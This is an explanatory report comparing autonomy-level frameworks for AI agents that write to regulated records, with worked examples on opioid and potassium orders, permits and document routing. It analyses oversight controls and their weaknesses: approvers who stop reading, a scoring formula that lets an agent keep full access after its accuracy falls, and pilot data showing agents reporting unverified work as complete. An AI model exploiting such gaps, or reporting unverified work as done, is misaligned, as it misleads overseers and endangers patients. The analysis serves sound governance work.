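# Levels of autonomy for AI systems that write to regulated records

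## What a regulated record is, and what it means to let an AI system write to it

When an AI system advises a doctor or a tax officer, that person reads the suggestion and decides what to enter. Some systems now make the entries themselves, recording prescriptions, test results, tax assessments, debts and payments in databases that the law treats as authoritative. Designers and regulators tend to grant this authority in steps, from reading records to drafting entries to making entries that nobody checks before they take effect. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating other software), says that once an agent acts, its failures are unwanted actions rather than bad advice.

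A system of record is the database whose entry counts as the authoritative version of a fact. TechTarget's *What is a system of record (SOR)?* adds that there must be only one for a given piece of information. The dose of a patient's heart drug may appear in a discharge letter, on a whiteboard and in a nurse's notes, but when these disagree the staff go by the patient chart. Similarly, a tax authority goes by its own file on a taxpayer, whatever the taxpayer's spreadsheet shows, and a bank goes by its ledger. An authoritative entry can still be wrong, and a court can set aside a tax assessment, but other people and programs will act on the entry until someone corrects it.

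A system of record becomes a regulated record when a law or a supervisor governs what it must contain, who signs it, how entries may change and how long the owner must keep it. For example, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the Food and Drug Administration's rules for the records it requires of companies. A company must keep an audit trail, which is a computer-generated, time-stamped log of every action that creates, changes or deletes an entry. It must keep this log for at least as long as the record. A change may not obscure the earlier entry, so a mistake stays visible after it is corrected. A signature must show the signer's name, the date and time, and the signature's meaning (review, approval, responsibility or authorship). It belongs to one individual, who may not pass it to anyone else.

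Hospitals have similar duties. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *42 CFR 482.24*, every entry in a patient's record must be legible, complete, dated, timed and authenticated by the person responsible. Noridian's *Order Authentication Requirements* quotes the same rule for orders, which must be authenticated by the practitioner who gave the order or another who is responsible for the patient's care. Tax files and bank ledgers have their own laws. These passages don't bar software from making an entry, but they require a person to authenticate it. An AI system that writes under a doctor's login therefore damages the record even when the entry is right, because the log wrongly shows the doctor as its author.

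### A changed dose, from the chart to the pharmacy

Suppose a doctor wants to raise a patient's dose of an opioid painkiller, and an AI system helps. The system first reads the current dose, other drugs and allergies in the patient's chart, which changes nothing in the record. It then drafts the new dose in a separate window. If the doctor closes the window, the draft is gone.

The next step puts something in the record. A staged write is an entry that sits there as a pending item and has no effect until someone releases it. HL7, the organisation behind a widely used standard for exchanging health data, has a status code for this. In HL7's *MedicationRequest Status Codes* (2023) an order with the status "draft" is not yet "actionable", for instance because it still needs sign-off. In the British health service, according to NHS's *Implementation guidance for populating and consuming the FHIR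 MedicationRequest resource*, such an order has not yet gone to the pharmacy. (HL7's "draft" is a staged write in the sense used here, since the order already sits in the record. The text in the doctor's separate window does not.)

To commit an entry is to make it authoritative and let others act on it. Committing an order, for example, changes its status from draft to active. For controlled drugs such as opioids, US law requires one person to commit the prescription by signing it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010) lets an "agent" (in 2010, presumably a nurse or a secretary) type in the prescription, but only the registered practitioner may sign it. The screen must show the patient's name and the drug, strength, quantity and directions while the practitioner authenticates with two of three factors: a password, a biometric such as a fingerprint, and a physical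 token. If anyone alters these details after the practitioner has marked the prescription as ready, the practitioner must review it again. An alteration after signing cancels the prescription. The software may not transmit an unsigned prescription, and the practitioner is responsible for errors that the agent typed.

Once the practitioner has signed, the software must send the prescription as soon as possible, and others then have records of it too. The pharmacy has a copy in its dispensing software and soon has the tablets ready. The insurer has a claim. A second clinic may check its own prescriptions against the new dose.

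### Why deleting the entry may not undo it

HL7 has separate codes for withdrawing a medication order, and the choice between them depends on what has happened outside the database. An order is "cancelled" if the patient has not yet received any of the drug and "stopped" if the patient has received some doses. The code "entered in error" covers an order that should never have existed, though HL7 notes that the pharmacy may already have dispensed the drug and the patient may have taken some of it. Changing the code does not recover the drug, and reversing the insurer's payment takes a separate correction in the insurer's own books.

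A dose change has a further weakness. It often means a new prescription plus an instruction to stop the old one, and the instruction has to reach the pharmacy. Watterson, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions*, measured how often it did at UW Health, an academic health system in Wisconsin. Until October 2017 a prescriber there recorded the stop in the clinic's chart, and someone then had to phone, fax or write to the pharmacy, which no rule obliged them to do. In the last year of that arrangement the clinics stopped 18,969 controlled-drug prescriptions. The share that the pharmacy's software also showed as stopped within 72 hours had crept up to only about 30 per cent by the end of it. UW Health then switched on CancelRx, which sends the cancellation down the same electronic route as the prescription. The share jumped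 by 77.7 percentage points and stayed up for the following year. (The figure allows for the number of stops each week, so one cannot simply add it to the 30.)

This study compared one health system before and after a change, and it measured whether two databases agreed, not whether patients were harmed. But these disagreements do affect patients. *CancelRx Case Study* cites a study from 2003 in which pharmacies still dispensed 5 per cent of the medicines that clinicians had meant to stop. Even a prompt cancellation can come too late. Watterson and colleagues describe a fraud in which the patient asks the doctor to redirect the prescription to a second pharmacy while an accomplice collects the drug at the first.

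The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had the same trouble on a much larger scale, caused by a coding error in ordinary record software with no AI involved. From October 2020, a new record system from the company Oracle Health sent wrong drug identifiers to a shared database whenever the VA's mail-order pharmacy filled a prescription. Patients received the right drugs, but hospitals still on the old system used the shared database to check for allergies and dangerous drug combinations, so those checks became unreliable. Staff noticed the error on 31 March 2023, and Oracle Health had a patch in place a week later. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) reports that the patch fixed new entries but left the old ones unchanged for about 120,000 patients. Some 67,000 of these patients had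 also received care and prescriptions at hospitals on the old system, and the VA did not know whether any had been harmed. A pharmacy council withdrew its request for corrected data because the faulty prescriptions would all expire within a year of the patch. The Office of Inspector General did not close its recommendation to correct the data until 6 February 2025, when it listed the recommendation as implemented.

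Case (2024), in *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*, told a congressional subcommittee that the search for the first fault had turned up related ones. Drugs that clinicians had stopped still appeared as active at hospitals on the old system. One patient's current prescription for prednisone, which the patient could not safely go without, did not appear, so staff at a residential programme did not order it. By the fifth day the patient was behaving strangely, and ended up in an emergency room after finding the active order on their own phone. The testers had checked that data travelled from the new system to the shared database, but not what a doctor receiving the data would see.

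An AI system that commits wrong entries would leave the same kind of trail, and restoring a backup of the chart would not remove it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which classifies AI agents' actions by whether someone can reverse them, includes a rule that having a saved copy of a file does not entitle an operator to treat payments, disclosures, access changes or triggered automation as reversible. Who approved the action makes no difference either, a point *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes when it separates human involvement from the reach of the software. An error in the opioid dose is easy to correct only before the system commits the entry.

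### Seven rungs

Numbered levels of automation come from engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels for remotely operated underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, from a human who does everything to a computer that decides and acts without regard to the human. Near the middle of the scale, one level has the computer act if the person approves, and another gives the person a limited time to veto. In 2014 SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defined six levels for driving, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the vehicle drives itself everywhere). Newer scales for AI agents follow the same pattern. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), for example, defines its levels by the user's role, which at the top level is an observer with an emergency off switch.

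The seven levels below are based on the commit, the step that writes an entry to the record, because withdrawing an entry afterwards may not be enough. A doctor who withdraws a prescription may also have to track down copies of it, whereas a driver who takes back the wheel usually only needs to change what the car does next. The levels are meant for comparing cases. They are not a standard, and no regulator has issued them.

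| Rung | What the system does with the dose change | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only | Reads the chart and answers questions about it | Writes every entry |
| 2. Draft outside the record | Proposes the new dose in a separate window | Copies it into the chart, or does not |
| 3. Staged write with prior approval | Places the new dose in the chart as a pending item | Releases each entry; without release nothing happens |
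| 4. Commit unless a person stops it | Places a pending item that takes effect after a set time | May block it within that time |
| 5. Commit with later review of every case | Makes the new dose active at once | Checks each entry afterwards |
| 6. Commit with later review of a sample | Makes the new dose active at once | Checks some entries afterwards |
| 7. Commit with no routine review | Makes the new dose active at once | Looks only after a complaint, an alarm or an audit |

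Rungs 3 and 4 can look identical on the screen, but they lead to different results if the doctor is called away and does nothing. On rung 3 the patient stays on the old dose, while on rung 4 the new dose goes to the pharmacy.

From rung 5 upwards, the system's write authority stays the same and only the amount of checking falls. How much this matters depends on the kind of error. If reviewers look at a random one in twenty entries, a single wrong dose has a 95 per cent chance of going unchecked. If a fault recurs in a hundred entries, reviewers have a better than 99 per cent chance of catching it at least once, assuming they recognise it when they see it. Sampling therefore works reasonably well for detecting that a system has gone wrong, but it gives individual patients little protection.

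The rungs rank systems by authority, so a system on a higher rung isn't necessarily more dangerous. A rung 7 system that records patients' heights may do less harm than a rung 3 system that stages opioid doses for approval by a doctor who no longer reads them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" among its open questions.

One product can also operate at several levels of autonomy at once. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that doesn't handle regulated records. Its AI agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. They must ask before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off routine confirmations. They must also always ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because such a write could change their own permissions. US rules for controlled drugs guard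 against the same danger among people by requiring two individuals to change who may sign. Similarly, a hospital could let an AI system commit a patient's new telephone number and stage a change of dose, but give it no way to edit the list of authorised prescribers.

### What to ask of each rung

Three questions make the cases comparable: what the system may write, who can override it and when, and what evidence earned it that authority.

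An AI system's write permission has to be narrower than "prescriptions". Permission to renew an existing dose is different from permission to raise it, and creating, changing and deleting entries are separate permissions.

An override is a person's power to stop, change or reverse an entry, and it does little good without a named person, a time limit and a way to reach everyone who has acted on the entry. The clinics at UW Health had a weak override by this standard before 2017, because any prescriber could stop a drug in the chart but most of the stops did not reach the pharmacy in time. It also matters whether the system can escalate, which means handing a doubtful case to a person instead of completing it.

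The most explicit scheme for tying autonomy to evidence comes from software development. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, nearly all with an evidence gate, a stated test the agent must pass before promotion to that level. The developer grants a level for one class of task at a time. Before an agent may release software unattended, it needs, among other things, a signed statement of where each piece of work came from and a log that others can replay. The agent is demoted automatically if later tests or results in use worsen past a threshold, for example after an upgrade of the underlying model. The scheme is a proposal, and it is designed for code, which a team can often test repeatedly before anyone relies on it.

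A dose change is harder to test in that way, and the most readily available evidence is how often doctors released the doses the system staged at rung 3. If the doctors had stopped reading the staged doses, a hospital would still see 99 per cent of them released, and might take that as grounds for promoting the system to rung 4.

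## Proposals that separate human involvement from write authority

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. It describes five levels, each named for the role left to the user. One of these roles is approver, which a doctor still holds even when releasing staged doses without reading them.

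| Level and role | Who does the work | What control the user has |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans everything, and the agent helps with single tasks on request | Full control; the agent acts on its own suggestions only after the user accepts them |
| 2. Collaborator | User and agent plan together and divide the tasks | Can edit the agent's work and take over a task at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no means of taking over |
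| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | Can approve or reject, and can list beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything | Can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch |

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has since used these roles. Some other scales, such as a clinical one that runs from A0 to A4, cover a single field.

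Feng and colleagues claim that the developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy, and that this choice is separate from the agent's capability. To show this, they keep the model and tools the same at every level and give the agent the same request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. Before writing the final report, the level 3 agent may ask what the user wants in it. The level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it, and the level 5 agent writes the report without asking. If they are right, a hospital can buy a more capable model without giving it more freedom, and a fairly weak agent can run unattended if its task is simple enough.

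Their proposed test for the levels fits this claim badly. In an "assisted evaluation", testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without any help. If it reaches a chosen accuracy, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, a user approves and rejects its actions, then advises it, and so on until it passes, and its level depends on how much help it needed. But two agents with the same design, neither of which ever stops to ask, could get different levels because one has a better model, so the test seems to measure capability.

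The scale is also the basis for a proposal that outside bodies issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate it, so a hospital that gave a certified agent a new tool for editing charts might have to renew the certificate.

The five roles leave out too much for regulated records. The "user" may be another AI agent, so software could fill the role of approver, which the US rules on controlled drugs would not allow. The role is also the same whether the agent is about to save a draft or pay out a tax refund. Feng and colleagues treat the agent's reach, which they call agency, separately from autonomy, but they don't divide it into levels. For example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and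 high autonomy.

### A second scale for what the system can change

Damir Safin and Dian Balta, of the Bavarian research institute fortiss, supply those levels in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. They keep the five roles, with the difference that their observer can intervene in the agent's work. Their second scale runs as follows:

1. The agent reasons over text that someone supplies.
2. It can also run safe local tools, such as a program that flags missing fields in a form.
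3. It can read outside sources, such as a case-law database, but cannot alter anything there.
4. It can write things that are cheap to undo, such as drafts, pending records and editable fields.
5. It can write things that are costly to undo, such as final submissions, payments and updates to authoritative records.

The distinction between levels 4 and 5 closely matches the one between a staged write and a commit, but the two can differ. Changing a patient's telephone number updates an authoritative record, which suggests level 5, but a clerk can correct the field in a minute, which suggests level 4. Level 4 seems right, judging by the effort needed to undo the change.

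Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approves it, so approval and reversibility are separate protections. The expected damage from a write is roughly the chance that a wrong entry gets through multiplied by the harm it then causes. An attentive approver lowers the chance, and being able to withdraw the write easily reduces the harm.

The two scales form a grid, and Safin and Balta mark four example configurations on it. The "baseline" is low on both scales, with a person pasting text into the agent and copying the answer into another system by hand. The "supertool" can make powerful and often irreversible changes, but only when a person commands each step. The "autonomous monitor" works without human involvement but can only read, like an agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. Posting a briefing is technically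 a write, though not to a system of record. The "transformative agent" is high on both scales and files a whole procurement case by itself while a person watches. Safin and Balta consider this the most valuable configuration and the hardest to deploy, for technical and legal reasons.

They also argue that the scales constrain each other. As people step back, they correct fewer errors, so the designer should leave the agent only actions it can handle alone. They draw this as a set of curves, each joining configurations that are equally "viable", but call the curves qualitative and assume no formula behind them. A designer can't use them to work out whether high-stakes writes with a human approver are better than low-stakes writes with a human observer.

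### One permit application and six tactics

Safin and Balta offer six tactics for moving a system around the grid. Checkpoints, escalation and delegation to other agents change how much people are involved. Tool provisioning, tool fencing and write staging change what the agent can do. Suppose a café applies to put tables on the pavement, and the city changes its permit agent one tactic at a time.

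| Change | What happens to the application | Autonomy | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The official pastes in the application and the agent summarises it | 1 | 1 |
| Tool provisioning: a read tool | On request, the agent looks up the café's licence and the street plan | 1 | 3 |
| Tool provisioning: a write tool | On command, the agent issues the permit in the city's register | 1 | 5 |
| Delegation | Specialised agents take over the official's checks, and the main agent issues the permit unprompted | 5 | 5 |
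| Checkpoint | The agent prepares the permit and waits for the official's approval, every time | 4 | 5 |
| Tool fencing | The write tool rejects everything except one-season permits for tables | 4 | 5, within a narrower range |
| Write staging | The permit enters the register as a pending item | 4 | 4 until release |
| Escalation replaces the checkpoint | The agent completes clear cases and hands doubtful ones to the official | 5, or 4 for doubtful cases | 4 until release |

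When the official controls the write tool, the agent is a supertool. Delegating the tool to the agent makes it a transformative agent, and correcting the register is then not enough to undo a mistake. The café may already have bought furniture and hired a waiter, and the city has to revoke the permit formally and perhaps defend an appeal. Delegation also makes errors harder to attribute. If the agent that measures the pavement misreads the plan, the city has to trace the mistake through two or more agents, none of which it can hold responsible.

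A checkpoint stops the work at a fixed step, however good the agent's output is, and an official can approve, reject or correct the permit before the work continues. Because the step is fixed, an auditor knows in advance where that review should have happened.

Fencing puts the limit in the tool. If the agent tries to waive a fee, the tool blocks the change, whatever the model inferred from the application. This is safer than an instruction in the prompt, which a model may fail to follow. Safin and Balta class fencing as a tactic that lowers agency, but the permit stays at level 5 because it is still hard to revoke. The level reflects the kind of write but not how many things the agent can write to, and the city cares about both.

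Write staging brings the agent down to level 4 by holding each permit as a pending item. If the register has no pending status, the city can build a separate holding area, which adds some delay. The grid gives the agent the same level whoever or whatever releases the item, but the seven rungs above put it on rung 3 if the official must release the permit and on rung 4 if the permit takes effect automatically after five days. Once escalation has replaced the checkpoint, something has to release the clear cases, and the grid has no separate level for release by a timer. The grid also groups rungs 5, 6 and 7 together, because the person is an observer and the write is hard to undo whether the city reviews every issued permit, a sample or none.

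Under escalation, the agent decides when to stop, for instance when its confidence falls below a set value. If it misreads the width of the pavement but is confident in the result, the official never sees the application. A checkpoint would at least send the plan to the official. Escalation therefore requires evidence that the agent is unsure in the cases it gets wrong, which overall accuracy doesn't provide.

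### A checkpoint dropped as accuracy improved

Safin and Balta describe a real decision of this kind at a public body that receives a stream of PDFs, emails and receipts. An agent decides which unit should handle each item, summarises it and forwards it by email. The designers blocked all writes outside this task. They considered adding a checkpoint where an expert would review the classification, the summary and a written justification before anything was sent. As the classifier became more accurate, the expected number of misdirected items became too low, in their view, to justify reviewing every item. They left the checkpoint out of the production system, which instead escalates an item to an expert only when the classifier's confidence is low.

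This promotion is based on evidence, but the paper doesn't give the threshold for it, the accuracy that the classifier reached, or the confidence below which an expert steps in. Accuracy matters because, at 50,000 items a year, an error rate of 1 per cent would send 500 items to the wrong unit, and 0.1 per cent would send 50. Without the missing figures, another public body could not copy the decision and an auditor could not check it.

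The rating of the email tool is also doubtful. The designers put it at level 4, easy to undo, partly because people who receive a misdirected item can correct the error. They considered write staging and decided against it. But correcting the error doesn't undo the disclosure if the wrong office has already read a citizen's medical details. Elsewhere, the paper uses sending a formal notification as an example of the supertool's powers, which it describes as "often irreversible". If the email tool belongs at level 5, the production system is a transformative agent whenever the classifier is confident.

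Their other example, a system that matches applicants with public funding programmes, has a similar problem. One agent turns each programme's criteria into rules a computer can execute, and writes them to a database without anyone signing off on each rule. The paper rates these writes as reversible, but refers to the "risk of irreversible rule generation" when it compares the two examples. Applicants can correct the profile the system draws up from their project description, and the system shows them any programme for which it couldn't reach a clear verdict. But if a faulty rule clearly excludes someone, they may never learn they were eligible.

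### How a system earns more authority

The grid describes where a system is and how to move it, but has no test for when to move it. *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, comes closer to a procedure. It has five levels of capability (C1 to C5) and five of permission (A1 to A5). Reviewers first rate what the system can do, which limits its permission level, so a C4 system can have A4 at most. They then ask whether the risk at a given permission level is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, where a person starts every task, the team must redesign the system.

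ExxonMobil applied this to two systems in use and held each one level below the highest level its capability allowed. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. The reviewers rated it C4 because it can break a request to "find and fix" gaps into steps and pass them to specialised agents. It runs at A3, with a supervisor approving consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt downstream data. The second answers engineers' questions about oil-field operations, which generate about 20,000 field reports to review each year. It is capable of A3 but may only advise (A2), because nobody can check its answers against an independent source and a wrongly sized piece of equipment cannot be corrected once it is down a well. The company can change a system's permission level without rating its capability again, for example when it has a better way to roll back repairs.

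The procedure's weak point is its reliance on what counts as "acceptable", which ExxonMobil judges with its existing risk questionnaires. It publishes no error rate that a system must achieve. The two cases show that a large company can apply the scheme, but they include no figures on errors or incidents before and after. A3 is also broad. It allows an action if a person approves it, someone can reverse it, or some other safeguard limits the harm. A system that waits for approval and one that commits first and relies on reversal can therefore both be at A3, although for a patient chart the first would be on rung 3 and the second on rung 5.

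*Soei*, the scheme for coding agents, sets numerical thresholds for moving up a level. An agent starts by suggesting code that a person applies. At higher levels it edits files, then completes work and leaves a person to review only the unverified or disputed parts, then runs several agents together, and finally releases software unattended. To run several agents together, it should have independent verification for at least 95 per cent of the tasks it reports as complete. In a pilot of 45 working sessions, the figure was 42 per cent (136 of 322 tasks). An estimated 23 per cent of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no check after the last edit (95 per cent confidence interval, 17 to 36).

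All 45 sessions came from one developer using one product, so other teams may have quite different rates. The prototype detects only whether a check ran, so a failed test counts as verification and the 42 per cent figure is generous. The automatic demotion has not been implemented, because the prototype only reads logs and cannot control the agent. The gates would need a set of test tasks with known answers and a component to enforce the result, and nobody has built either.

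In the pilot, 40 of the 3,548 file edits that agents requested never succeeded. A log that records each edit when the agent requests it would list these 40 as done. An audit trail for a patient chart should therefore record a new dose only after the database confirms it.

Amazon's cloud computing business comes closest to a formula. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes four tiers and a score from 0 to 100, computed over an agent's last 50 actions:

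score = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency

Every new agent starts in the lowest tier, where it can only read, however well it did in tests. From 41 points it may write, with human approval for high-risk actions. From 71 it may execute and modify, and the system flags anomalies for review. From 91 it has full access, and people only audit it afterwards. To be promoted, an agent must keep its score five points above the next tier's lower limit for the whole window, but demotion is immediate. An agent also loses its tier if its safety score falls below a separate minimum, even if its total is high, so efficiency can't make up for dangerous behaviour.

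The same does not hold for accuracy. Suppose an agent gets full marks on everything else and completes 84 per cent of its tasks correctly. Its score is 0.25 × 84 + 75 = 96, which is enough for promotion to full access. Its accuracy could then fall to 64 per cent and it would still have the 91 points needed to keep that access. The safety floor might not catch this, because an agent that enters a wrong dose through a permitted tool can still meet the definition of safety, which is respecting its boundaries and using only permitted tools. The published version has no floor for accuracy, though a hospital could add one, since AWS offers the weights and limits as a starting template.

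Fifty actions is also a short record. Even 50 flawless entries are consistent with a true error rate of almost 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. To show that fewer than one dose in a thousand is wrong, the agent would need about 3,000 flawless entries, each properly checked by someone.

AWS uses people's rejections as evidence too. If operators reject 30 per cent of an agent's proposals, its safety score can't exceed 70. This works only if the operators read the proposals, and doctors who release everything would never trigger it. Mixing invented cases with known answers into the agent's work is a better safeguard against inattentive reviewers. In a patient chart, these cases would have to concern invented patients, or the test itself would falsify a record. A gateway separate from the agent's own software also enforces the tiers by blocking forbidden tools and hiding them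 from the agent. When one agent delegates to another, the lower of their two tiers applies. AWS designed all this for its own products and reports no results from its use.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes that agents advance through four stages by "demonstrated reliability", but it sets no thresholds. It illustrates the idea with an email agent but doesn't evaluate that agent.

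### The case against a single numbered scale

Some engineers had rejected numbered levels of autonomy long before anyone applied them to AI agents. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of such levels. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), has a section titled "Defining Levels of Autonomy is Not Useful". The same task force thought that the military used too little automation.

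The Defense Science Board objected that a ladder of autonomy levels makes people think of a vehicle as operating at one level for a whole mission. A mission consists of many functions, several of them simultaneous, and people and computers may divide each one differently from one moment to the next. A drone can follow its route by itself while a person interprets its pictures. Developers who aim for the next level also tend to neglect the displays that show operators what the machine is doing. The Board blamed this for brittle designs that needed extra staff. It wanted designers to look at who makes which decisions, how this changes over a mission, and what is lost with each gain in automation. For example, a system that performs best under expected conditions may cope badly with surprises.

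A year later, *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) added that autonomy has at least two dimensions. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness, because a failure would have been so expensive that a team of engineers managed them closely. A machine with a lot of freedom and little ability is over-trusted. Since a machine can be high on one dimension and low on the other, it may have no clear place in a single ranking. Bradshaw and colleagues also object that levels divide the work between person and machine but don't address teamwork. A machine that does its task well can still be a poor partner if nobody can tell what it is doing or when it will finish.

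Thomas Sheridan, whose ten levels of 1978 began this approach, has replied that people misused them. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him as writing that the levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation". He gave the US road-safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that don't suit their context. The Defense Science Board had similarly treated his scale as a vocabulary for describing who is doing what at a given moment. Endsley, in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, likewise treats the level of autonomy as one design choice among several, alongside which function to automate and when. These arguments are a good defence of using levels to describe systems, but they give less support to *Soei* and AWS, whose agents are supposed to move up the levels.

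A second axis answers part of the objection by separating an agent that reads legislation all night from one that issues permits all night. A scale of human involvement alone would put both at the same level. Safin and Balta also set the level for each step, so one system can have an approver for doubtful items and an observer for the rest, which partly answers the complaint about fixed levels. But the proposals don't all add the same axis. ExxonMobil's capability and permission correspond closely to self-sufficiency and self-directedness, while the grid's agency concerns what a write affects and how hard it is to undo. A hospital deciding about opioid doses needs at least three dimensions: how good the system is, what it may write and how closely a doctor checks it.

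None of these axes does much to improve teamwork. In the document-dispatch example, a separate agent writes a justification for every classification, which should help an expert who has to review one. But that agent works from a summary and the classifiers' output, so its argument may be plausible yet unrelated to how the document was actually classified. Endsley also points out that the more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and be able to take over. Escalation probably makes this worse, because once the checkpoint is gone, the experts see only the items that are hard for the classifier and get no practice on the easy ones.

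## AI-prepared orders in the patient record

In 2026 Oracle Health and Epic, two large American vendors of hospital record systems, shipped AI tools that help prepare orders. Oracle Health's agent creates orders for tests, prescriptions and referrals, while Epic's tool drafts notes and suggests orders. According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for managers of academic hospitals, Epic's "Chart with Art" can query clinical data by itself and fill in order sets, which are bundles of orders that doctors usually place together.

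Words like "creates" and "suggests" don't establish which rung a tool is on. A created order may be a pending item that waits for a doctor (rung 3) or an active order that the laboratory can already see (rung 5). A suggested order may be only a line of text beside the chart (rung 2). A hospital can find out which kind of tool it has bought by letting the tool prepare an order in a test copy of the record, closing the chart without signing, and checking whether the order appears on the laboratory's screen.

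By law, software may not transmit an opioid order unsigned, so an AI-prepared one has to be a staged write. The federal rule on authenticating hospital orders is looser. It also covers spoken orders, which a nurse may carry out before the doctor signs, so requiring a signature doesn't guarantee that an order waits for it. Whether an order for a routine blood test waits for a signature depends largely on state law and on how the vendor and the hospital set up the software.

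Other software in the same hospital may act without waiting for a person. According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, agents that handle prior authorisation (an insurer's agreement to pay for a treatment) submit determinations to insurers without a person triggering the submission, and some inbox tools can send replies to patients.

### Five levels for one potassium order

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a five-level scale for such software, from A0 to A4. They assign a level to each combination of task and action in a particular hospital workflow, so one product can be at A2 for prescriptions and A3 for routine blood tests. The level depends on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises each case. Liu and Liu also describe how much the software influences the decision, how far ahead its actions reach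 and how far its scope can adapt, but they don't base the level on these features.

Potassium replacement is a useful example because it is routine but dangerous. Too little potassium in the blood disturbs the heart's rhythm, and too much can stop the heart. *Don't stop the heart*, a 2026 preprint on how language models dose potassium, warns that even small dosing errors can be lethal. Suppose a patient's morning blood test shows a potassium level of 3.2 millimoles per litre, slightly below the usual lower limit of about 3.5. The doses and limits in this example are illustrative.

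| Level | What the software does | What the doctor does | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0. Informational support | Shows the result, earlier results and the hospital's guideline | Decides on treatment and writes the order | 1 |
| A1. Advisory decision support | Recommends 30 millimoles by mouth and a repeat test | Writes the order, or does not | 2 |
| A2. Human-confirmed execution | Places the complete order in the chart as a pending item | Checks and releases this order | 3 |
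| A3. Bounded delegated action | Makes the order active, within limits set beforehand | May block it in time, or review it afterwards | 4 to 7 |
| A4. Adaptive autonomous management | Manages the patient's potassium for days, changing doses and test times as results arrive | Supervises the treatment as a whole | 4 to 7 |

Level A3 includes orders that nobody ever looks at. It also includes orders that take effect after ten minutes unless the doctor blocks them, because not blocking an order doesn't count as authorising it. A hospital that reports "A3" to its board should therefore also report how many orders someone reviews, and when.

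### From advice to an executable order

Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the "action-enablement boundary". The doctor makes the decision at both levels, but the task changes from writing an order to checking one. At A1 the doctor has to choose the drug, dose and route, and may notice while doing so that the patient is already getting potassium through a drip. At A2 the AI has already filled in those fields, and the doctor can release the order with one click.

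It also matters when the clinician sees the AI's output. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) distinguishes sequential workflows, in which the clinician reviews the case before seeing the output, from concurrent workflows, in which the output is available from the start. A pending order usually creates a concurrent workflow because it is already in the chart when the doctor opens it. The hospital could hide the order until the doctor had recorded a view, but it would then lose much of the convenience of having the order prepared.

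A2 also introduces errors that advice can't cause by itself. The agent's text may correctly recommend potassium by mouth while the order it fills in is for an intravenous dose. A staged order can also go out of date. Suppose the agent stages 30 millimoles at seven o'clock, a nurse gives the same amount under another doctor's order at eight, and the first doctor releases the staged order at eleven. The patient gets twice the intended dose, even though the order was right when the agent prepared it. A staged order for potassium therefore needs an expiry time, or a fresh check of the chart when the doctor releases it.

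For A2, Liu and Liu require the authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. On a natural reading, a doctor who signs twenty pending orders with one click has given explicit authorisation, but not authorisation specific to each case. To be informed, the doctor needs to see at least the potassium result, when the blood was drawn, how well the kidneys work (they remove excess potassium) and what other potassium the patient is getting. Even then, the doctor may not read this information, since clinicians are prone to automation bias.

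American device regulation also takes the doctor's review into account. The Food and Drug Administration updated its guidance on clinical software in January 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026) explains that software falls outside device regulation if it lets a doctor independently review the basis for a recommendation. A typical example is a warning about a drug interaction before the doctor signs a prescription. The article is an opinion piece by an emergency doctor who has joined an AI company and favors wider use of such software. According to the article, the exemption doesn't cover software that acts without a doctor, so a potassium agent couldn't rely on it at A3. At A2 the agent might qualify if it showed its reasons, though preparing an executable order goes further than giving a warning.

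### From a doctor's release to delegated action

The step from A2 to A3 is the "delegation boundary", beyond which the software can execute an action without "contemporaneous, case-specific authorization". The word "contemporaneous" matters when a doctor approves treatment in advance. For example, many hospitals have protocols that let a nurse replace potassium without calling the doctor each time. Suppose a doctor orders the protocol for a patient on Monday, and on Thursday an agent applies it and makes a dose active. The doctor has authorised potassium replacement for this patient, but not Thursday's dose in light of Thursday's blood test. By Liu and Liu's definition the agent is at A3, although the hospital may regard it as just carrying out the doctor's order.

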